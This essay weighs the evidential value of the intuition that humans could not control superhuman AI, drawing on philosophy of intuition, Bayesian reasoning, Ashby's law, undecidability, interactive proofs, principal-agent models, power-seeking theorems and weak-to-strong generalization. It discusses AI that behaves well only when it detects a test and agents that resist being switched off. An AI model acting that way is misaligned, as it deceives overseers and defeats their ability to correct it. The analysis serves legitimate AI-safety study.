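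In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, Williamson (2004) wants philosophers to stop talking about intuitions, because he thinks the word hides how often people dispute what the evidence is. He thinks our evidence consists of facts we know, and that we should not replace those facts with reports about our own minds. If a detective knows that the window is broken, her evidence is the broken window rather than her impression of it. In *E = K, but what about R?*, he points out that if evidence were only a matter of how things seem, a consistent and blinkered Holocaust denier might do very well by that standard.

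By Williamson's standard, someone who knows that uncontrolled superhuman AI would be dangerous can use that fact as evidence. But people disagree about whether anyone knows it. They can agree that many people have this intuition, but Cloos explains in a critique of Williamson that it is hard to infer a conclusion about the world from a premise about someone's mind. A reliable link between the two would help, just as a reliable thermometer lets us infer the temperature from its reading.

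Experimental philosophers test intuitions by asking ordinary people about the cases that philosophers discuss. In 2001 one team found that students with East Asian backgrounds were much less likely to give the standard verdict on a well-known type of case about knowledge. Some philosophers concluded from such findings that intuitions are unreliable. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) reports that quite a few of the claimed differences between groups have not held up. It also cites a 2021 review by Joshua Knobe that found intuitions surprisingly stable across cultures and levels of education.

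A stable intuition can still be wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. The control intuition could be a similar illusion, even if everyone shared it.

### Checking a prediction

People sometimes dismiss a view as "only an intuition". The blog post *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011) quotes Williamson's reply that the mere fact that someone judges something to be so is no reason to doubt it. A commenter on the post answered that intuition is one particular way of reaching a judgement, and that we have good reason to think it is unreliable. This objection needs evidence of unreliability, which we can look for when the intuition is a prediction.

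The philosopher Robert Cummins argued that we should not trust intuitions until we have calibrated them, as an astronomer might test a new telescope on a familiar object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whatever we used for the check would itself need checking, and so on for ever. It also notes that observation is little help in checking most philosophical intuitions, such as those about whether a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

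These are good objections to demanding calibration everywhere, but they do little to exempt the control intuition. We don't have to calibrate every other source of evidence before asking whether people who feel alarmed by a powerful stranger are usually right. People could also test the intuition against what they observe, such as whether a machine resists being switched off.

Huemer himself thinks our intuitions about an imaginary case are especially unreliable when we never meet it in normal life, it looks like a familiar case, and the right answers to the two cases differ. Nobody has met a superhuman machine, and it is easy to picture one as a powerful and hostile person. Our intuition about the machine is therefore unreliable if it would behave very differently from such a person, but if it would behave in much the same way, the resemblance is a reason to trust the intuition.

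### Two meanings of "evidence"

A person who says there is no evidence that AI will destroy humanity may be using "evidence" in a narrow sense. The online essay *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) uses the word as in "evidence-based policy". It contrasts evidence with opinions, intuitions and anecdotes, and requires results that withstand wide scrutiny and replication, so the control intuition is not evidence by this standard.

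In probability theory, evidence for a claim is anything that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A faint smell of smoke is evidence of a fire, even if nobody has confirmed it. An intuition of danger is also evidence if people are more likely to have it when the danger is real.

There are good reasons for the stricter sense of "evidence". Outsiders can't inspect somebody's unease the way they can repeat an experiment, and a regulator who accepted scientists' unease would also have to consider company executives' confidence. Courts similarly exclude some hearsay even though a juror might find it informative. The essay's author, who lives in Finland, has seen politicians adjust forecasts for projects such as railways until the figures support the decision they want, and fears that forecasts about AI rest on equally convenient assumptions.

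Commenters replied that a government without rigorous studies must still decide what to do, and that leaving things as they are is also a decision. The author answered that money can go to causes with good evidence. But one commenter pointed out that better evidence for one cause does not show that it will do more good.

The essay also quotes the International AI Safety Report, which describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. A cautious official could decline to base a law on the control intuition and still let it affect how urgently she funds research. It would be a mistake to conclude that nothing should change one's estimate of the risk just because no study has demonstrated it.

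### Who could have a trained intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was best known for research on errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied how experienced firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein largely agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback. A nurse who cares for newborns can develop a feel for infection because she sees many babies and soon learns which were ill.

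A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker players never know which card is coming, but good moves tend to win money over thousands of hands. So our uncertainty about how a superhuman AI would behave doesn't by itself rule out a skilled intuition about it. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has any experience with such an AI to learn from.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease. An AI developer could be misled in a different way, by a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Each test the model passed would make her more confident without making her intuition more accurate.

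Nobody meets both conditions for superhuman AI, including the founders of the field. Nor could anyone learn from an extinction, since no one would survive it. But several groups have practice at something related.

| Who | What they have practised judging | Feedback | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who test AI models | Whether a current model will misbehave | Fast, unless the model hides what it does | Models far more capable than the tester |
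| Computer security specialists | Whether an intruder can get past a defence | Often fast, but there is none from break-ins that nobody notices | Intruders who can outthink the whole profession |
| Animal trainers | Whether an animal is about to attack | Fast | Animals cleverer than the trainer |
| Almost everyone | Whether a more powerful person means harm | Frequent, but often slow or ambiguous | Powerful agents without human motives |

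The best case for relying on such experience is that some lessons about power may apply to any agent. A child learns on the playground that someone stronger who wants the same toy is a problem, and adults learn similar lessons from landlords and governments. If the danger comes from conflicting aims and having no way to stop the other side, it shouldn't matter much whether the other side is human. Security specialists may have the most relevant experience, because their opponents look for whatever the defenders overlooked.

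The control intuition may be unreliable for machines because much of our skill at judging people depends on human cues. We watch faces, ask about reputations and guess at motives like our own. A machine might have none of the resentment or greed that makes powerful people dangerous, or it might seem friendly for reasons unrelated to its aims. Earlier comparisons between weaker and stronger parties also gave different answers depending on the cases chosen. Experience of people and animals therefore gives the control intuition some support, but less than a nurse's experience gives her intuitions.

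Calm intuitions about AI fail the same test. An engineer who has trained hundreds of models may have a good feel for whether the next one will work, but no practice at judging whether a superhuman one would stay under control. Feeling very sure doesn't help either. Kahneman and Klein conclude that how a judgement feels to the person making it is not a reliable sign of its accuracy.

### Strong intuitions and weak conclusions

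In 2012 Ben Goertzel debated the risk from AI with Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute, a research group that regarded advanced AI as extremely dangerous. Goertzel said that people at the institute had a strong intuition that superhuman AI would be a catastrophe, but that their arguments showed only that it "might plausibly kill everyone". He admitted, "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition." He felt strongly that OpenCog, his AI project, could reach human-level intelligence and would become benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that this was plausible.

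The arguments did support two compatible conclusions, that a superhuman AI might plausibly kill everyone and that an AI people raised carefully might plausibly turn out kind. The sides disagreed about how likely each outcome was, and they judged that mainly by intuition.

Wei Dai (2012), in *Strong Intuitions. Weak Arguments. What to Do?*, suggested that bystanders to a disagreement judge how reliable each side's intuitions are and weight the two positions accordingly. They could consider what kind of thinking produced the intuitions, how many people hold them and how accurate those people's past intuitions have been. Suppose the worried side puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent and the calm side at 5 percent. A bystander who trusts them equally would arrive at 42.5 percent, while one who trusts the calm side three times as much would arrive at about 24 percent.

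It is hard to decide how much weight each person's intuitions deserve. A commenter pointed out that Goertzel had believed his earlier AI company was close to success when the dot-com bubble burst, yet human-level AI still looked far off in 2012. This is a reason to discount his intuitions about how soon his designs will work, but it has less bearing on whether a finished system would be kind. Another commenter complained that the institute's best-known figures had little practical experience of building AI. That is a reason to discount their intuitions about what a system can do, but little reason to discount their intuitions about its motives.

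Participants in the debate also have a stake in the result. Williamson observes that philosophers benefit psychologically and professionally when the intuitions on their side are strong, so we should expect some wishful thinking about how strong they are. Wei Dai suggests that participants facing an important decision pretend to be bystanders and discount their own intuitions as they would a stranger's. This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow for someone who has defended a view for twenty years.

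Several commenters compared the debate with mathematics, where people also rely on intuition. Most mathematicians believe that the standard rules of arithmetic will never produce a contradiction. One commenter argued that this belief has support that intuitions about advanced AI lacked: long use has turned up no contradiction, nearly everyone who has considered the question agrees, and the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved the rules consistent from other assumptions. Mathematicians also train their intuitions on strange examples that break plausible-sounding rules, but in 2012 there was little AI to train intuitions on. Researchers can now test their expectations on capable systems every day, but not yet on one that is generally superhuman and out of control.

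### How far one intuition should move a belief

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, so that out of 1,000 equally likely futures, AI is dangerous in 100 and safe in 900. Suppose also that people have the control intuition in 90 percent of the dangerous futures and 80 percent of the safe ones, because almost any powerful and unfamiliar machine would trigger it. They have the intuition in 90 dangerous futures and 720 safe ones, so a person who has it should put the chance of danger at 90 out of 810, or about 11 percent.

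If people have the intuition in only 30 percent of the safe futures, they have it in 270 of them instead of 720. The chance of danger is then 90 out of 360, or 25 percent. The intuition may be equally strong in both examples, but it raises the estimate by 1 percentage point in the first and by 15 in the second.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of having the intuition if AI is dangerous, divided by the chance of having it if AI is safe. It is 90/80, or 1.125, in the example with many false alarms, and 90/30, or 3, in the example with fewer. To update a belief, we multiply its odds by this ratio. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is 25 percent again.

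The table shows how the answer depends on the false alarm rate and the starting estimate, assuming people have the intuition in 90 percent of dangerous futures.

| Chance of the intuition if AI is safe | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.125 | 1.1% | 11% | 53% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% | 60% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.9% | 25% | 75% |
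| 10% | 9 | 8.3% | 50% | 90% |

An alarm that goes off almost always is more informative when it stays silent. In the example with 80 percent false alarms, people feel calm in 10 dangerous futures and 180 safe ones. Someone who feels calm should therefore lower their estimate of danger from 10 percent to about 5 percent, a much larger change than the alarm would have caused. Anyone who dismisses the control intuition because everyone would have it anyway should be curious about knowledgeable people who lack it.

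All these percentages are made up, and *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* warns that made-up numbers are still made up after someone puts them into a model. The calculation can't measure how dangerous AI is, but it is useful for showing what the two sides need to argue about, which is how often people would feel this way about a safe machine.

Some of that can be investigated. If a woman feels the same dread about a chess program as about an agent that copies itself to other computers, her false alarm rate is probably high. If her unease depends on what a machine can do and whether anyone can stop it, the rate may be lower. The experiments on OmegaAI and Corion suggest that ordinary people respond inconsistently to greater intelligence and only slightly to greater autonomy. These results give little support to a likelihood ratio of 9.

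The intuition is conditional, so it should not raise every estimate of AI risk by the same amount. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone will build a superhuman machine and lose control of it. If the intuition raises her estimate that such a machine would do great harm from 10 to 25 percent, her estimate of great harm by this route rises from 2 to 5 percent.

### A thousand people with one source

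Weak evidence from each person can appear strong when many people share the intuition. With a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 per person, fifty independent people who shared it would raise a 10 percent estimate of the danger to about 98 percent, and a thousand would make the danger practically certain. But people who don't share the intuition would have to count too, and on the same figures each of them would cancel out nearly six who do.

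The calculation is absurd because the people are not independent. If a thousand people read the same weather forecast and take an umbrella, the umbrellas are no better evidence of rain than the forecast was. A rough formula gives the number of independent opinions to which a group is equivalent:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their judgements, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if everyone always makes the same mistakes. For a thousand people with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1,000/500.5, or about 2 independent people. Ten people already give 1.8, and with this correlation the answer never exceeds 2, however many people are added.

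| Correlation | 10 people | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Statisticians apply this formula to averages of equally correlated measurements, so it gives only a rough idea of how to combine intuitions. Two people's independent intuitions would raise a 10 percent estimate to a little over 12 percent if each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and to 50 percent if each had a ratio of 3.

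Nobody has measured how strongly the control intuition is correlated between people. The correlation is probably substantial, since people share an evolutionary history and have seen many of the same films. Experts' intuitions can be just as correlated. One commenter on Wei Dai's post thought that people who stayed on that forum developed their intuitions about AI by learning to think more like Eliezer Yudkowsky. If so, the intuitions of a hundred members might provide only as much evidence as those of Yudkowsky and a few others. Likewise, the intuitions of a hundred unworried engineers might provide only as much evidence as those of a few, if they all trained in the same laboratories and own shares in the same companies.

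Another person who shares the intuition may add a lot of evidence if they reached it by a different route, but adds little if they belong to a group that already agrees. Agreement between a prison officer and a computer security specialist who had never discussed AI would be more informative than agreement between two friends who had read the same book. Someone who came to the view against her own interests would also deserve extra attention.

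### Counting the same thing twice

A single person can make the same mistake as a crowd. Suppose a man reads the argument about the gorillas and raises his estimate of the danger from 10 to 25 percent. The argument also leaves him uneasy, so he counts his unease as further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and arrives at 50 percent. But if the unease came entirely from the argument, he would have felt it whether or not AI was dangerous, so once he has taken the argument into account, the likelihood ratio for his unease is 1 and he should have stayed at 25 percent.

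An intuition can also be counted twice when it comes first and the argument afterwards, as Goertzel thought happened in his debate with Muehlhauser. The starting estimate may already include the intuition. A woman who says her estimate is 10 percent "before considering the intuition" may have picked 10 percent rather than something lower because the idea of superhuman AI has always made her uneasy. If the unease deserves a ratio of 3 and is already in her estimate, she would have said about 4 percent without it. Multiplying her odds by 3 again would raise her estimate to 25 percent, which counts the unease twice.

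Huemer discusses a puzzle about perception in which Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. Because of this belief, his face looks angry to her, and she then takes that look as evidence that he is angry. Similarly, someone who already expects AI to be hostile may find a chatbot's clumsy sentence sinister and count it as confirmation, while someone who expects AI to be friendly may find it charming.

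We can partly test for double counting by imagining that a particular argument had turned out to be wrong. If the unease would disappear, it probably came from the argument and adds no further evidence. If it would remain, it probably has at least one other source, which could be anything from long experience with powerful people to films like *The Terminator*. An intuition that persists may still be wrong, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after we measure them and find that they are the same length.

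### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also does not show how much a person knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends two further measures. His example is a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. We know that one side in six has a star, so our Belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
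- Plausibility is what remains after we subtract the evidence against it. Two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- Probability is an estimate that uses the sides we have seen. One in three has a star, so the probability is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. If we turned the die over and saw the other sides, the gap would close and all three numbers would be the same.

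This approach treats an unreliable intuition differently than ordinary probability does. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies 80 percent Belief in his guilt. The other 20 percent is the chance that we have learned nothing from her, not evidence that he is innocent. If we treated the control intuition as 20 percent reliable, it would justify 20 percent Belief that AI is dangerous, and the other 80 percent would be ignorance.

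Suppose the intuition that a smarter machine will be kinder is equally weak evidence of safety. Lohn describes several ways to combine conflicting evidence. One of them, Yager's rule, counts the conflict as ignorance. Under this rule, Belief in danger is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent, and so is Belief in safety. The other 68 percent is ignorance, so the Plausibility of danger is 84 percent. Lohn's formula for converting these figures back into a probability gives danger 50 percent, the same as heads on a coin we know is fair, although we know far more about the coin.

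Lohn also uses these measures to examine a disagreement among forecasters. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent, while a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it and how much they thought they didn't know. But Lohn expects they also differed in Belief, because the concerned group gave weight to past cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones.

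The warning about shared sources applies here too. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 4.5 and 6 percent certain of a catastrophe and who each admit to 70 percent ignorance. Their combined Belief is nearly 8 percent if their evidence is independent, which is more than either had alone, but it should be about 5 percent if they have merely read the same articles.

Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining evidence can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that analysts have had less practice with these measures than with probability. The measures are also hard to act on. A minister who hears that danger has 16 percent Belief and 84 percent Plausibility learns how little anyone knows, but still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence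 is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert who has only the control intuition might have to answer "weak" to both, and an estimate of 25 percent alone would not reveal that.

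## Formal and experimental work on weaker parties supervising stronger ones

Mathematics, economics and computer science contain many results about weak supervisors and strong subordinates, which could give an expert better evidence than the control intuition alone. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that the idea of AI surpassing human control was highly contested, and that many of the bold claims in these papers lacked support. But they searched for phrases like "existential risk" and "human extinction", and much of the most relevant work, such as research on how a slow computer can check a fast one, doesn't mention catastrophe.

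### Having enough responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956. By "variety" he meant the number of different states something can be in, or of different things it can do. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) illustrates the law with an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. The robot must be able to distinguish at least four situations and act differently in each. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) gives the law as a ratio:

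variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances / variety of responses

Suppose a machine can do 12 different things and its overseer has only 3 responses. The overseer can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4 (12/3). If only one outcome is acceptable, she needs 12 responses.

This seems to support the intuition, since a more capable machine can do more things than its overseers can prepare for. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* also describes a broader version, in which a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. If that were always true, people could never control a machine more complex than they are.

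However, Ashby's arithmetic assumes that each disturbance needs its own response, and often one response handles many. A single padlock can block many different plans for a burglary. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off can keep a room at 20 degrees despite the countless ways the air might move, because the owner cares only about the temperature. Cutting the power to a computer stops it whatever it was doing. Ashby's law is more of an obstacle when people want to keep a machine running and approve its good plans while blocking its bad ones, because they then need to make as many distinctions as the machine's plans require.

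The overseer must also be willing to respond. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety), and only effective variety counts towards control. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks the capacity to keep a room warm. A company with an off switch has the capacity to stop its AI, but might still not be in control of it if using the switch would mean losing its biggest customers.

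Ashby also wrote about amplifying a regulator's abilities. People can use tools, including other AI systems, to make distinctions they couldn't make by themselves. They would then need some reason to trust the tools.

### Predicting what a program will do

Another argument is that people can't control a superintelligent machine because they can't predict what it will do. It relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Computer scientists call such a yes-or-no problem "undecidable", meaning that no single method always gives the right answer.

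Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that deciding whether a program will harm people is undecidable too. Their proof imagines a perfect harm checker and derives a contradiction:

1. Take any program T, and run it in isolation so that it can't hurt anyone.
2. Add an instruction to harm people as soon as T stops.
3. The combined program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
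4. The harm checker could therefore tell us whether T stops. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. They conclude that no containment method can block such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't assume that the machine is smarter than the checker. Even a superintelligence couldn't build a perfect harm checker for every program that schoolchildren might write. The theorem limits what anyone can predict about arbitrary programs, so it is weak evidence that weaker parties in particular can't control stronger ones.

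The theorem is also compatible with a checker that errs on the side of caution. A customs officer who turns away every parcel she can't inspect will reject many harmless ones, but she won't let a bomb through. Similarly, people could refuse to run any program unless they had established that it was safe. The theorem implies only that they would sometimes refuse a harmless one.

Individual cases can also be easier than the general problem. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016 nobody had proved whether about 40 candidates with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. A company has to check only the system it is about to release, not every possible program. But the leading five-state program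 dates from 1989, so it took 35 years to confirm the answer for programs far simpler than any AI system.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They argue that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties instead of building an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops, and in principle people could test its response to every possible input. But even a message of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, could take around 10³⁰¹ forms, which is too many to test.

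Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter in which a separate program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. An agent that runs a network over and over might never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop. They acknowledge that stopping makes a system's alignment checkable but does not make the system aligned. The filter also needs a judge that can recognise harmful outputs, and recognising them is much of what made the problem difficult.

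Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered formal verification, which checks software mathematically. They objected that it works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people would want a superintelligent machine to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about what engineers will manage to build, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

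*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that no method of certifying a highly expressive AI can be infallible, complete and tractable all at once. Roughly, no method can pass only safe systems, pass all of them and finish in a practical amount of time. Safety inspectors in other fields usually give up completeness, closing a few sound bridges to avoid opening one that will collapse.

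Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and draws on several fields to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable but concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also argues that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. By that standard he is probably right, since nobody can guarantee that a complicated machine will never fail.

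In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the scholar Tamlyn Hunt used Yampolskiy's argument to call for a global pause. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough. A system that fails once in a million years and one that fails every week are both imperfect, and we can't tell from undecidability which one a superintelligent machine would resemble.

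### Checking an answer

People can often check an answer that they could never have found. Computer scientists have studied an extreme form of this since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker with modest computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. A good method lets the prover convince the checker of true claims but almost always exposes false ones.

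Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published a famous example in 1986, which concerns graphs. A graph is a set of dots joined by lines, like a railway map that shows only which stations are connected. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are really the same map with the stations renamed. With 50 stations there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to match the names on one map to those on the other, so the checker can't try them all. The prover claims that two maps are different, and she tests the claim as follows:

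1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two maps.
2. She redraws it with the stations shuffled and renamed at random, and shows the copy to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which map she copied.
4. She repeats this 20 times, flipping the coin again each time, and rejects the claim if the prover makes even one mistake.

If the maps are different, the prover can compare the copy with both and always answer correctly. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited intelligence has to guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Another ten rounds would reduce this to about one in a billion.

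This refutes any general claim that the weak can't check the strong, however large the gap. Such checking is possible for a wide range of problems. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a weak checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time.

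The checker's success depends on the rules of the exchange. Her question has an exact answer, the prover can't see her coin, and it can only reply, so it can't bribe her, threaten her or take over her computer. Interactive proofs also control only what she believes, so a prover that answers every question honestly could still do something terrible elsewhere.

Many important questions people might ask an AI are also much vaguer than whether two maps match. Someone who asks a machine whether a new economic policy will be good for the country can't check the answer by shuffling maps and asking again. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed extending the idea to such questions by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, each pointing out the other's errors. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a weak judge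 can settle the same broad class of problems as in Shamir's theorem. With a human judge, the proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, which may be true of some subjects and not of others.

Proofs also offer a partial way around undecidability. People could require a machine to prove that each program it writes is safe, and refuse to run any program without such a proof. A small, well-understood program can check a proof mechanically, even if the proof was very hard to find. Someone would still have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof.

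### Paying an agent who knows more

An employer rarely has proof that her accountant has done his best, so she relies on pay, contracts and the threat of dismissal. Economists use principal-agent models to study how well these work, with the employer as the principal and the accountant as the agent.

Suppose a job is worth 12 to the principal. Doing it costs the agent either 2 or 6, with equal odds, and only he knows which. The principal makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the agent accepts if it covers his cost.

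If she offers 6, he always accepts and she makes 12 − 6 = 6. If she offers 2, he accepts only when his cost is 2, so on average she makes half of 12 − 2, which is 5. She does better to offer 6. If she knew his cost, she would pay 2 half the time and 6 the other half, and make 8 on average, so not knowing it costs her 2. In this case the agent gains the same amount on average, because half the time he gets 6 for work that costs him 2. Economists call this gain an information rent.

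| Value of the job | Average profit if she knows his cost | Profit from offering 6 | Average profit from offering 2 | Loss from not knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 96 | 94 | 49 | 2 |

Her average loss never exceeds 2, however valuable the job is, because she can always offer 6, which overpays him by 4 in half of all cases. Making the agent cleverer doesn't change this limit if he can only accept or refuse. She does better when two such agents, with independent costs, compete for the job. If the lower bidder receives what the other asked for, she pays 5 on average and makes 7. If the agents secretly agree to ask for 6, she makes 6 again.

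In 2019, Robin Hanson argued that economists' many models of agency give little support to the idea that agency problems get far worse as agents get smarter. He imagined a rich 12-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable agents. Among actual child kings, Henry VI kept the throne throughout his childhood, but Edward V was deposed as a boy.

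Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They agreed that the models don't predict enormous rents for clever agents, but they found this much less comforting than Hanson did, because economists had rarely modelled agents more intelligent than their principals. Small changes to a model's assumptions also often changed its results, and the models usually assume that someone will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson still thought the theory could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI systems might gain in more ordinary circumstances.

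Their reading seems the better one for a large capability gap. The bound of 2 holds because the principal knows every option the agent has, and the agent can't change the rules. Suppose he also has an option that never occurred to her, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that he uses it to cause damage of 1,000. She thinks she will make 6 on average, but her true expected result is a loss of 14. The contract doesn't protect her against this option because she didn't know about it. A more capable agent is more likely to find such options, and an agent that could overrule the courts wouldn't need them.

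### Whether an agent would want to change the rules

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most goals would give an agent a reason to gain or keep power. The paper formalizes part of the instrumental convergence thesis and defines power roughly as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

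A small example shows how the theorems work. An agent can let someone switch it off, or it can stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. Each of the four outcomes gets a reward drawn at random from the same range. Being switched off is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the four, which is true for a quarter of possible goals. For the rest, the agent does better to stay on. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, staying on would be better for 99 percent of goals.

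The theorems extend this to much more complicated situations, as long as one option leads to every outcome the other does, or an equivalent one, and to additional outcomes. Whatever rewards the outcomes start with, the option that leaves more outcomes within reach is at least as good as the other for at least half of the ways to shuffle those rewards among the outcomes. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the argument to imperfect agents, provided that changing the agents' goals readily changes what they do.

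These results support the harm premise more than the control premise, because they concern what an agent would gain from resisting, not whether it would succeed. They also treat possible goals symmetrically, while developers choose what to reward. In the small example, if the random rewards range from 0 to 1 and the developer sets the reward for being switched off at 2, the agent will always let people switch it off.

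The answer also depends on how we count outcomes. In the example, "switched off" is a single outcome, which makes sense if the agent cares only about its own state. If it cares about the rest of the world, many different outcomes could follow the switch-off, and some may suit it very well, just as a gardener who wants an oak to grow can get that result even if the gardener dies first.

Philosophers have mostly accepted the mathematics and questioned what follows from it. Thorstad's objection that having a use for power is very different from trying to disempower humanity applies here, because an agent could keep its options open just by saving money. Gallow found a similar tendency in his imaginary agent Sia but thought it only weakly supported fears of catastrophe. Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem about optimal policies to predict how trained AI systems will behave,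 because training doesn't generally produce an agent that maximises its reward.

### Strong models that learn from weak ones

Experiments can test supervision with real models, but so far only with models that people can already check. In *Weak-to-strong generalization*, which OpenAI published in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people train an AI system that is better at a task than they are. No such general system existed, so they used a small model in place of the people.

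They trained the small model on a task using correct answers and then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained a much larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers. The measure of success was how much of the gap between the small model and this comparison model the weakly supervised one closed:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (comparison model's score − supervisor's score)

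If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the comparison model 90, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the comparison model, or half of the gap. If the student had only imitated its supervisor, it would have recovered none of the gap.

With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over its supervisor's labels, it recovered nearly 80 percent. GPT-4 could do this because it had already learned a great deal about language before the experiment, and the labels mainly indicated which of its abilities to use. Similarly, a talented pianist can learn from a teacher who plays worse than she does.

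The method did much worse at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, recovering at most about a fifth of the gap. That was discouraging, since companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well. Burns and colleagues also warned that their setup might be easier than the real problem. A future model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's, because it will have read so much human writing.

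Later work has explained part of the effect. Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025 that a student can outperform its teacher even when both are very simple networks that differ mainly in size, so the effect doesn't require anything like GPT-4. Stopping the student's training early helps, because the student picks up the general pattern before it learns the teacher's errors. The researchers also proved limits on how far such a student can surpass its teacher.

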